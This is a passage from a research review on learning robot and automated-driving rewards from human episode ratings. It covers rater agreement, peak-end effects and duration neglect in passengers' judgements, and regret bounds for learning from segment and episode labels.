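Splitting the judgement of an episode into several questions can also help. For *VABench* (2026), a test of robots' spatial skills, three annotators judged 3,360 episodes on nine yes-or-no criteria. In 97.41% of episodes, all three agreed on whether the robot had identified the right target, partly because the answer was nearly always yes. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.723 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though *VABench* argues that kappa understates agreement when one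 answer dominates. More than 1,100 episodes received a yes for the target but ended in failure, and a single success label would not have recorded that the robot got the target right.

Developers can raise agreement by training their raters. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, used crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. After the developers added instructions and filtered the answers, the workers' labels matched experts' labels 98% of the time. Such training is useful when the developer already knows what good behaviour looks like, but less so for finding out what passengers want, because raters who follow the developer's criteria no longer reveal their own.

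### When longer stretches are hard to judge

Comparisons work badly when both runs are bad. White and colleagues point out that a rater who must choose the better run cannot also say that both are bad. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests with simulated raters, therefore includes a rater who skips such pairs. Real people may still prefer one. In *RoboArena* (2025), where evaluators compare two robot policies on the same task, both policies once failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver. The evaluator preferred the one that had at least put the cloth near a banana. If a reward model learns only from the choice, this failure counts as a win, just as a completed task would.

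People also struggle when runs differ in several ways at once. In 11% of the comparisons in *RoboArena*, the evaluator's preference did not match the scores they had given for partial success. Sometimes the evaluator preferred one robot despite equal scores, for instance because the other was sluggish or had succeeded by luck after several attempts. Before their main study, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of runs. All gave safety or efficiency as their top priority, but many also looked at how smoothly the arm moved or how it held the can. One participant first thought the robot must not knock the can over, then changed his mind when he saw that it could pick up a fallen can, so his early and late labels followed different rules. Another missed a small collision with the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

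People also have trouble comparing very similar clips. *S-EPOA* (2024) and *CLARIFY* (2025), two methods for learning from comparisons, both include tests in which people compared clips with known returns. The smaller the difference in return, the more often people chose the wrong clip or could not tell the two apart. Methods that select informative questions can make this worse, because the pairs with the most uncertain predictions are often hard for people to compare.

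In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. With one method, people steered the arm through five demonstrations. With the other, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred that method. But they did not find it significantly easier, even though many had struggled to steer the arm.

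Some participants complained about the wait, because the program needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for fifteen. One person found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons, and suggested that the robot explain, for example, which path avoided a collision better.

The program had chosen questions by a rule called volume removal. This rule looks for the pair whose answer would rule out the most candidate reward functions, and ignores whether a person could answer. It can even favour a pair of identical runs. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether you would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. They propose choosing questions by their information gain instead:

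information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here H is uncertainty in bits, E is an average over the robot's current beliefs, and w is what the person wants. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted, because the person might still have trouble choosing. For the two merging speeds, both terms are close to one bit, so the robot would learn almost nothing from the answer.

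In a second study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 answered questions about the robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in mixed order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, those questions also included fewer pairs they could not tell apart. People always compared two runs of the same kind, so the choice of pairs alone made judging easier.

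Another remedy is to tell people what a question is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people compared the paths of a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. In some sessions, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance from a laptop. Naming the feature lowered workload on the NASA-TLX, made questions easier to answer, and led to a learned reward closer to the one participants had been asked to teach. But some people felt constrained. One did not know how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

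The same trade-off appeared in simulations. When one feature was unclear at the start, answers about it helped at first, but results got worse after more questions because the answers didn't show the learner how to weigh that feature against the others. Learning how people weigh features against each other is one of the main reasons to ask about a whole run, so focusing people on one feature gives up part of the benefit.

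Labellers often have to wait when the robot learns between questions. In the human tests of *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable comparisons, five labellers waited while the agent trained and the program produced new clips. Developers can avoid the wait by collecting all labels in advance, but then people never judge what the robot learns afterwards.

### The burden of comparing everything

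The number of comparisons can burden people more than any single comparison does. A set of m options forms m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the options roughly quadruples the pairs. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tested how this affects people who tire easily. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched recordings of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen, then expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

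There were 153 pairs to compare, and participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire about the settings took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds.

Free comments scored better than comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but took slightly more effort and caused slightly more frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the extra effort and frustration to one participant who was still exhausted from the comparisons.

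This is strong evidence against asking people to compare every pair, but weaker evidence against comparisons in general. Merker and colleagues used only ten comparisons per task because their program chose informative ones. Shankar and colleagues also did not test which method led to the best robot behaviour, since the comparisons were incomplete.

### The missing test of length

Nearly all of these studies change the form of the answer, the choice of questions or the help that raters receive. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent 21 minutes comparing clips in pairs and 21 minutes comparing them in groups. Comparing groups led to an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and to better policies in seven of ten sessions. Like the results of White and colleagues, this shows that the form of feedback matters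 when clip length stays the same.

There seems to be no published study of robots or simulated agents in which people always give the same kind of answer and only the amount of behaviour they judge varies. Researchers in other fields may have run one, but for robots and cars, the claim that whole runs are easier to judge than single steps has no direct experimental support yet.

The closest evidence is from Kharyal and colleagues, who remarked that 50-step clips of Hopper were too short. Their remark concerns the same task and kind of rating, but they give no measurements for the shorter clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made a similar observation about clip length and answering time while choosing a clip length for their own experiments.

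Comparing two studies gives a rough hint of how judging time varies with length. White and colleagues' participants spent 6.9 seconds on a pair of clips lasting one or two seconds. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people using the ordinary screen spent about 12 seconds on a pair of complete runs lasting up to eight seconds. If most of those runs were close to eight seconds, people needed less time per second of behaviour when the stretch was longer. But the two studies used different people, robots and screens, so the difference may have little to do with length.

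A proper test would also have to separate how much of a run people watch from how much of it they judge. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), a method for teaching an agent to avoid danger, the evaluator watches the whole trajectory and then labels each segment as safe or unsafe. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that asks about single steps but groups the questions by episode to give people context. If raters do badly with isolated short clips, the reason may be missing context rather than difficulty judging short stretches. Researchers could check this by showing everyone the whole run and varying only how much of it each answer covers.

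Researchers comparing segments of different lengths would have to choose their question carefully, because the same answer can mean different things at different lengths. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* counts a segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, a rule meant to keep evaluators consistent. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 10% of ten-step segments would be unsafe, compared with 87% of 200-step segments. Raters could agree almost perfectly on the longer segments by calling all of them unsafe.

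## Passengers' ratings during a ride and after it

Raters can be consistent and agree with each other but still summarise a run badly. An episode label is a single answer about the whole run, and a passenger who gives it at the end of a ride has to rely on memory. Many learning methods assume that this answer reflects the sum of the values of the run's steps. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption by recording how people feel from moment to moment and then asking them about the whole experience.

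### Films, medical procedures and cold water

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students twelve plotless film clips. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. While watching, students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

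Tripling the length of a clip raised its score on average, but by much less than if people had added up their feelings. The long unpleasant clips averaged 65 millimetres and the short ones 55. For pleasant clips, the averages were 53 and 50, a difference that could be due to chance. The long version of a clip of waves on a beach even scored lower than the short one (45 against 51), although the average momentary rating stayed positive throughout.

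Fredrickson and Kahneman call this duration neglect, meaning that the length of an experience has little or no effect of its own on how people judge it afterwards. According to the peak-end rule, people rely mainly on the most intense moment and the last one. The sum of a student's most extreme rating and their average rating over the last ten seconds had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall score for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With this sum held constant, length had almost no correlation with the overall score.

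The experiment is better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose clips during which people's feelings changed little, so the peak, the end and the average were hard to tell apart. They also calculated average feelings, but the averages added no new information.

Pain during a medical procedure can vary much more. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones. Patients rated their pain every 60 seconds during the procedure and, within an hour after it, judged the total pain. These judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant, even though they were asked about total pain.

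Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, tested the effect of the ending directly. In one trial, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant but made the ending milder. They judged the longer trial to be less painful, although they could tell which had lasted longer.

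### How a learner misreads the rating

Suppose that a passenger's discomfort during each five seconds of the 30-second drive is a number from 0 to 10. A simple version of the peak-end rule takes the average of the worst number and the last:

peak-end score = (worst + last) / 2

In drive A, the car brakes hard early on. In drive B, it brakes equally hard at the end. Drive C is the same as drive B, plus five more seconds that are uncomfortable but not as bad as the braking.

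| Drive | Discomfort in each five seconds | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 4 | 22 | 3.1 | 6 |

A passenger who averages discomfort over the ride gives drives A and B the same rating, while one who follows the peak-end rule rates B as much worse. A learner that assumes each rating is the sum of the discomfort at every step cannot attribute the second passenger's higher discomfort rating for B to the hard braking, because both drives contain it. If the recorded state includes the car's location, the learner may instead attribute the extra discomfort to the last street before the destination.

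Drive C contains all the discomfort of drive B plus five more seconds of milder discomfort, yet its peak-end score is two points lower. A model that treats the score as the sum of discomfort over the ride would wrongly infer that the extra five seconds reduced the passenger's discomfort by 2. A car trained on such ratings could learn to keep driving for a while after an emergency stop so that the ride ends with milder discomfort.

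Averaging can also mislead the learner, but only if drives differ in length. A ten-minute drive with a constant discomfort of 3 has 20 times the total discomfort of a 30-second drive at the same level, yet both would get a rating of 3. A learner that treats the ratings as totals would infer that each second of the longer drive was only a twentieth as uncomfortable. The developer can correct this by multiplying each rating by the drive's length. Peak-end ratings have no equally simple correction, because drives with very different totals can get the same score.

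### When the average predicts better

The peak-end rule has strong support, but other formulas also fit people's judgements. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 estimates from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgements. The average of all moments predicted overall judgements about as well, while the length of the experience had almost no effect on them.

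The two scores are hard to separate because experiences with a bad peak and a bad end usually also have a bad average. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 people did mental arithmetic for five to nine blocks and rated their discomfort after each one. A few minutes later, they rated their total discomfort. This rating correlated at 0.86 with their average discomfort, 0.84 with the worst, 0.76 with the last and −0.03 with the length of the task.

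Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, tried to separate the average from the peak-end score. Fifty-four students rated the intensity of their emotions while listening to songs and later judged each song as a whole. Used alone, the average and the peak-end score predicted these judgements almost equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. In a model with both, the average had more than twice the weight (0.59 against 0.26), but the peak-end score still improved the prediction.

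For ordinary experiences, the average of people's feelings during the experience best predicts how they judge it afterwards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a study with samples from three countries in which people judged a whole day. The best predictor was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Average feelings also best predicted how happy people remembered their holidays to be. Li and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule predicts better when feelings are more intense and the experience falls into more distinct parts.

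A passenger may judge a routine commute by something like its average, because it is more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy, but may judge a ride with an emergency stop mainly by that frightening moment. If so, a developer could not use one formula to convert all the ratings into totals, and the error would be largest for the rides that matter most for safety.

The timing and wording of the question also matter. According to Li and colleagues, the influence of the peak and the end weakens between three and seven weeks after the experience. A passenger who rates a ride on getting out does so well before then. Back and colleagues (2025) found that peak and end effects in people's reports of well-being depended on whether the question was general or specific. The study did not involve passengers, but they might also weigh the end of a ride differently when asked about its braking than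 when asked how it was overall.

### Ratings of automated drives

The natural test would be to have passengers report their feelings throughout a ride and then give one rating at the end. Researchers have already used push buttons, joysticks and handsets to track people's trust or comfort in real time, according to the review *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023).

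Such recordings show why a passenger's last feeling is a poor label for the whole ride. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which people continuously rated their comfort while an automated vehicle drove, in some conditions with a pedestrian ahead. Comfort generally rose again once the vehicle had stopped safely. A passenger who judged the ride only by how it ended might therefore give a good rating to a car that had frightened them seconds earlier.

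In *Beyond Snapshots*, Bosch, Bohmann and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) compared a single rating with a continuous one. They analysed ratings from 41 people in a driving simulator and 21 in a real automated car on a test track. The car drove at up to 30 kilometres per hour with a safety driver.

The frustration came from a deliberately confusing tablet, not from the driving. In one drive, for example, a "boss" phoned to send the passenger to a different meeting, and the passenger had seven minutes to work out how to change the destination. Another drive had an easy task for comparison. After each drive, passengers rated their frustration on a five-point scale. After the last drive, they watched videos of the drives and moved a joystick to show how frustrated they had been at each moment.

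For this kind of frustration, the single rating was closer to an average than to a peak-end judgement. The average joystick value had a correlation of 0.57 with the single rating in the simulator and 0.69 in the real car. A peak-end score based on the highest value and the average of the last minute had slightly lower correlations, at 0.54 and 0.63. In a statistical model, the average explained about 33% of the variation in the single ratings, while the peak-end score explained 21%. Adding the peak-end score to the average barely improved the model.

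Bosch and colleagues' design does not support a claim as strong as their conclusion that future studies can neglect memory effects. Both ratings came from memory. People gave the joystick ratings about 10 minutes after the last drive in the simulator study and about 45 minutes after it in the real-car study, when they already knew how each drive had ended. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that this order might explain why the peak-end score did not help. Some of the correlation may also exist only because people remembered which drives had the easy task. Even the average left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

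*Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su, Brooks and Jia, 2023) compared "continuous" and "discrete" ratings, both given after the ride. Ten people with an engineering background sat in a stationary simulator and watched 27 recorded rides of about 30 seconds, each twice. After each ride, they pressed a button, harder for more discomfort, and then chose a number from 1 to 7 in a phone app. "Continuous" refers to the button's scale, not to when people gave the rating.

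Ratings from the app were more repeatable than those from the button. Su and colleagues divided the lower of a person's two ratings for the same ride by the higher, so that 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.82 for the app and 0.74 for the button. When they merged the seven levels into three, the averages rose to 0.92 and 0.87, but fewer levels leave less room for disagreement. A one-level difference also lowers the ratio more at the comfortable end of the scale, where ratings of 1 and 2 give 0.5, than at the other end, where ratings of 6 and 7 give 0.86.

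Su and colleagues also report a lower bias for the app, 0.07 against 0.09. They had no independent measure of comfort, so they took the average of a person's two ratings as the true value. Their bias is therefore half the difference between the two ratings, which is another measure of repeatability. A person who gave too much weight to the ending both times would have a bias of zero. The study supports using a numbered scale instead of a pressure button, but it does not show whether ratings from either one summarise the ride well.

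In *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort*, Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat (2022) compared two ways of collecting ratings during a simulated ride. In one study, participants pressed a button for yes or no to say whether the driving was comfortable, safe or natural, and could do so as often as they wanted. In the other, they said a number from −5 to +5 at set points. Each of the three automated driving systems got more positive than negative answers in both studies.

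The spoken numbers can show how much better one system is than another, while the buttons let passengers react whenever something happens. Because the studies differed in both scale and timing, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The comparison suggests that a simple yes-or-no button can reveal the same broad pattern as an 11-point scale, but it doesn't cover ratings given after the ride.

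Live ratings can be stable over long periods when researchers average them over a whole drive. In *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, 28 people took two automated drives in a simulator and repeated the experiment a year later. They pressed a lever to report their discomfort continuously from 0 to 100. Their average ratings for whole drives correlated at 0.62 to 0.82 across the year, so people who felt more discomfort than others in the first year tended to do so again. The correlations would be just as high if everyone had become 20 points more comfortable, and they do not show whether people disliked the same moments.

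Some of this stability may come from the passengers. Their initial trust in automation was the personal factor most strongly linked to discomfort. If nervous passengers happen to ride on difficult routes, a developer who pools the ratings may mistake a difference between people for an effect of how the car drove on those routes.

### The passenger and the annotator

A passenger feels the braking and may fear a crash, while an annotator watching a recording feels neither but can replay it. The film, pain and music experiments concern people's own feelings, so they are evidence about passengers. So are the ratings in Peng and colleagues' studies and in the one-year study, although a simulator removes the danger. Su and colleagues' participants had to imagine sitting in the car, but they watched recordings from a stationary seat, so their ratings are better evidence about annotators. In the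 DLR study, people gave the single ratings as passengers and the joystick ratings as annotators of their own rides.

Annotators can also neglect duration. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged someone else's unpleasant experience from discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 as less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contained five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration added only 3%.

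Forgetting cannot explain this result, because the original demonstration of duration neglect did not involve memory, as Liersch and McKenzie (2008) point out in *Duration neglect by numbers*. They found that the neglect disappeared when people saw the ratings as a graph instead of a list of numbers. Developers could try something similar by showing annotators a graph of the car's braking next to the video, though such a graph does not record how a passenger felt.

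Telling people in advance what they will judge may also help a little. In a second experiment with the same film clips, Fredrickson and Kahneman asked 96 people to rank the clips at the end of the session. For unpleasant clips, the average correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among those who knew about the ranking beforehand and 0.12 among those who did not.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, treat a run's value as the sum of the values of its steps. They acknowledge that the peak-end rule may conflict with this assumption, and they looped their videos so that annotators could rewatch them. Rewatching helps an annotator who has forgotten how a run began, but not one who remembers the whole run and still gives the ending too much weight.

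## Mathematical results on how often feedback must come

Theorists who study episode labels replace the fallible rater with a fixed formula that assigns each run a label, then calculate how fast a learner can improve. Their theorems show how much a learner can gain from labels of a given length and form.

The usual measure is regret, the total reward that a learner loses by not using the best policy from the start. If V* is the expected return of the best policy and Vₖ is the expected return of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

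Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

Suppose the best policy earns an average of 10 per drive, and the learner's first three policies earn 2, 5 and 9. The regret after three drives is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. If the learner never improved, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of drives, K. Most of the theorems below guarantee growth in proportion to √K, so the average regret per drive halves when the number of drives quadruples. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret is no worse than the bound, while a lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better than the bound on the hardest problems of a given kind.

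### Solving for the step rewards

Efroni and colleagues assume that the label is the sum of the step rewards and that the learner has a recording of the states and actions. The learner can then count how often each kind of step occurred and treat every drive as an equation whose unknowns are the rewards for each kind of step.

Suppose there are only two kinds of step, smooth steps worth s and jerky steps worth j. A drive with 8 smooth and 2 jerky steps scores 6, and a drive with 5 of each scores 0:

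8s + 2j = 6
5s + 5j = 0

The second equation gives j = −s. Substituting this into the first gives 6s = 6, so a smooth step is worth 1 and a jerky step −1. The learner can therefore calculate the value of each kind of step without anyone scoring individual steps.

A third drive, twice as long, has 16 smooth and 4 jerky steps and scores 12. Its equation, 16s + 4j = 12, is the first drive's equation doubled, so it adds no information. If the learner had only the first and third drives, it could not tell the true values from s = 0.75 and j = 0, or even from s = 0.5 and j = 1, which would value jerky steps above smooth ones. The learner needs drives with different proportions of smooth and jerky steps, because even a thousand drives with the same proportion would not help.

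In practice the rewards vary at random, so the equations do not agree exactly. Efroni and colleagues therefore use least squares. They write nₖ for the list of step counts in drive k and Rₖ for its score, and look for the list of step rewards r that minimises

Σ (nₖ·r − Rₖ)² + λ‖r‖²

The first part penalises step rewards that predict the scores badly. The second part, with a small weight λ, penalises large step rewards, which gives a single answer even when several sets of step rewards fit the scores equally well. This answer can be quite wrong at first. After only the first drive, with λ close to zero, the estimated rewards would be about 0.71 for a smooth step and about 0.18 for a jerky one, because the method spreads the credit over all the steps in the drive. The drive with five jerky steps corrects this.

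The learner must also choose policies that produce informative drives. One of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms adds a bonus to the estimated return of policies whose mixture of steps differs from that of earlier policies. Another, called Thompson sampling, draws a random reward function that fits the data reasonably well and acts as if that function were true. Regret grows with √K for both, but the first has a better bound and requires an impractical amount of computation.

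Some ambiguity always remains, and some of that is harmless. If a car sounds its horn every time it brakes hard, the scores cannot show whether passengers dislike the horn or the braking. This matters only when evaluating a policy that brakes hard without the horn, but the bonus leads the car to try such policies.

The total also gets noisier as the run gets longer. If each step reward lies between 0 and 1 and varies independently, the total over 300 steps can have a standard deviation as high as √300 / 2, or about 8.7. One hard brake changes the total by at most 1, so the learner needs many drives to detect its effect.

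### A verdict instead of a number

Chatterji and colleagues study a label that is only "good" or "bad". They describe a run τ by a list of features φ(τ), give each feature an unknown weight, and add up the weighted features to get a hidden score z = w·φ(τ). The probability of a good verdict is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the logistic model, and its S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. A run with a hidden score of 0 has a 50% chance of a good verdict. The chance is 98% at a score of 4 and 2% at −4.

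Because the verdict is random, the learner estimates the weights as those that make the observed verdicts most likely. It then chooses the policy that looks best after adding bonuses for uncertainty about both the weights and the effects of its actions. Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret, the number of good verdicts missed compared with the best policy, grows with √K here too, so one verdict per episode is enough to learn from.

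The best policy for collecting good verdicts may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose a car near the end of a drive can either stay behind a lorry, which leaves its hidden score unchanged, or overtake, which raises or lowers the score by 3 with equal probability. After a bad drive with a score of −4, staying behind gives a 1.8% chance of a good verdict. Overtaking raises this to 13.5%, the average of 26.9% if the score rises and 0.1% if it falls. After a good drive with a score of +4, staying behind gives a 98.2% chance and overtaking only 86.5%. The best action therefore differs between the two cases, even if the lorry, the road and the car's speed are identical.

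This makes planning much harder, because the learner has to choose actions for whole histories instead of single states. Chatterji and colleagues give a faster algorithm for problems where the features of a run are sums over its steps and the learner can explore every feature well enough. But its regret grows somewhat faster with K.

The example also shows that the number of good verdicts is a questionable goal for a car. A car trained this way can gain by taking risks once a drive has gone badly, because it has little left to lose. Du and colleagues instead treat verdicts as evidence about the step rewards, and the learner maximises the expected sum of those rewards. With that goal, overtaking is worth the same as staying behind, whatever happened earlier, and the best action depends only on the current state and the time left.

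### How many segments to judge

Du and colleagues cut an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give the learner one label for each. Every step reward lies between −r and r. With good-or-bad labels, the regret bound of their algorithm contains the factor

exp(Hr / 2m)

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and r is 0.5, so Hr = 10. With a single label for the whole episode, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. With ten segments, it is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with nearly the same factor, so no algorithm could avoid it on the hardest problems.

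The cause is the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Suppose a perfect drive has a hidden score of 10 and a slightly worse one has 8. The perfect drive gets a bad verdict about one time in 22,000, and the worse one about one time in 3,000. Nearly every label is "good" in both cases, so the learner might need thousands of drives to detect any difference. If people instead judge ten segments that share the score equally, each segment has a score of 1 in the perfect drive and 0.8 in the other. The chances of a good verdict on a segment are then 73% and 69%, a difference that is clear after a few thousand labels.

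The problem therefore comes from verdicts that are nearly always the same, which can happen for reasons other than length. In the hard problems that Du and colleagues construct for the lower bound, every action earns a positive reward, and the learner has to find the slightly better ones. Asking raters a stricter question might help in such a case. If they called a drive good only when it was better than most recent drives, the verdicts would split more evenly and give more information about small differences.

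With numerical totals, by contrast, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. Apart from logarithmic terms, Du and colleagues' bounds for known transitions (where the learner already knows how likely each action is to lead to each state) grow with √(HK) whatever the value of m. They explain that more segments provide more observations, but each observation covers less behaviour and reveals less about an episode's return, so the two effects cancel.

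In this model, the random variation comes from the steps, and the rater adds no error. If a person scores ten segments of a drive, those scores add up to the same number, with the same random variation, as a single score for the whole drive. The ten scores give more information about each segment, but the learner needs to predict totals to choose a policy.

The cancellation depends on where the error comes from. If the rater's error in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of one point, the sum of ten segment scores has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, compared with 1 point for a single score of the whole run. The single score would then give a better estimate of the total, provided that people can score a whole drive as accurately as a clip. Segment scores would be better if errors grow quickly with length, and the theorem does not show which case holds.

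Liu and colleagues extend both results to problems with too many states to list. They describe each step by d features, such as speed and distance to the next car, and assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The bounds then depend on d instead of the number of states. The bound for verdicts still contains the factor exp(Hr/2m), and the bound for totals still hardly depends on m. The extension matters for driving because a car almost never meets exactly the same state twice, but real traffic is unlikely to be linear in any short list of features.

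### What the simulations add

Both groups tested their algorithms on small artificial problems. For verdicts, Du and colleagues used a problem with nine states and five actions. The best action led to a rewarding state 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. Each run had 30,000 episodes of 100 steps, with r = 0.5 and 1 to 100 segments per episode. Averaged over 20 runs, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. For totals, they used only three states and 1,000 episodes, because those algorithms need much more computation. Regret barely changed when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many.

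The verdict simulations confirm that regret rises with fewer segments, as the theorem predicts, but they cannot confirm the size of the increase. Going from 20 segments to one raises exp(Hr/2m) from 3.5 to about 72 billion. But no episode can lose more than 100 points, the difference between a return of 50 and one of −50, so regret over 30,000 episodes cannot exceed three million. The lower bound also does not apply to such a short experiment, because it holds only after a number of episodes that itself grows exponentially and exceeds 10²¹ for one segment in this setting.

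Liu and colleagues used a milder setting with 24 steps and r = 0.1, where the factor is only 3.3 for one segment and 1.05 for 24. Over 20,000 episodes with 30 states and six actions, regret still fell substantially under verdicts as m increased, but changed little under totals. This is more reassuring because the effect appeared at a scale where the formula is believable. However, the learner's actions in the 30-state problem did not affect the next state. Two of the six actions earned an immediate reward and the others earned nothing, so no action had the delayed consequences that are common in driving.

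### Equal and unequal segments

Raters might prefer a drive to be cut between manoeuvres, but this usually makes the segments unequal. Liu and colleagues let the algorithm choose the cuts after it has seen the run, and ask whether that can speed up learning from verdicts. In their bound, each segment of length ℓ adds a term of roughly exp(ℓr), and regret grows with the square root of the sum of these terms. Because the exponential curve keeps getting steeper, lengthening one of two equal segments raises the sum more than shortening the other by the same amount lowers it. For a fixed number of segments, the sum is therefore smallest when all have the same length.

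Cutting the earlier episode with Hr = 10 in half gives a sum of e⁵ + e⁵, or about 297. If one part instead has four-fifths of the steps, the sum is e⁸ + e², or about 2,988, which makes the regret bound about 3.2 times as large. In simulations with four and six segments, equal cuts led to the lowest regret. Regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven, especially when one segment was very long.

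If the two parts have 55% and 45% of the steps, though, the bound rises by only about 6%. On the 30-second drive, that would mean cutting after 16.5 seconds instead of 15, perhaps at the end of a left turn instead of in the middle. The shift is probably worthwhile if it makes the rater's verdict even slightly more reliable. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether equal segments are best or only look best under their method of proof. They have no lower bound for this case, and another algorithm might benefit from well-chosen cuts.

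### Scores with several levels

A score from 1 to 5 lies somewhere between a verdict and an exact total. It might be expected to help with long runs, because a rater could call two drives good and still give them different scores. Elahi and colleagues analyse such scores for whole episodes with L levels, numbered from 0 to L − 1. Each level i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and the probability that the rater chooses it is

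P(score = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

With two levels, this reduces to the logistic model. The learner tries to maximize the expected score, and as with verdicts, the best policy may depend on the history of the episode.

Elahi and colleagues prove that regret grows with √K, apart from logarithmic terms, if the learner already knows the transition probabilities. The bound grows with L, so the theorem does not show that more levels speed up learning. The bound also contains a factor of exp(8B), where B limits the size of the weights, and this factor is about 3,000 when B = 1. In their grid-world experiments, they used a smaller bonus than the one in the theorem, which can be very large in practice. They also restricted the search to policies that ignore history.

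The formula also treats the levels as separate categories. It does not encode that a 3 lies between a 2 and a 4, so the learner has to infer this order from the data and estimate L lists of weights instead of one. A model that used the order might need fewer labels.

### A label without a recording

In all the results so far, the learner has a full record of what it did. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a learner without that record, which chooses a policy and sees only the total score after the episode runs. In the example with smooth and jerky steps, the learner would see the scores 6 and 0 but not the step counts, so it could not write down either equation.

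Regret still grows with √K, but it also grows exponentially with the length of the episode, H. If there are A possible actions and W possible states at each stage, the regret of Zhuo and colleagues' algorithm is roughly (AW)ᴴ√K. They also prove that no algorithm can in general do better than Aᴴᐟ²√K, even with only two states at each stage. With three actions, Aᴴᐟ² is 243 for an episode of ten steps and 59,049 for one of twenty.

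Without a record of the run, the learner can only compare complete policies, and the number of these grows rapidly as episodes get longer. With a record, it can use what it learns about jerky steps in one drive to predict the score of another. Much of the success of learning from one label per run therefore depends on the record. Some problems have enough structure to make up for a missing record, such as choosing a few items from a sequence of offers when each choice uses part of a fixed allowance. In that problem, the exponent depends on the number of states at each stage and not on the length, and in simulations Zhuo and colleagues' algorithm did about as well as one with access to every step.

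The worst case seems remote for robots and cars because they record their states and actions, but a recording can miss what the passenger reacted to. If a passenger gives a low score because a cyclist came too close, and the sensors never detected the cyclist, the learner gets a record of an ordinary drive with an unexplained low score. For that part of the reward, it is in much the same position as Zhuo and colleagues' learner.

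### Whether single-step labels are needed at all

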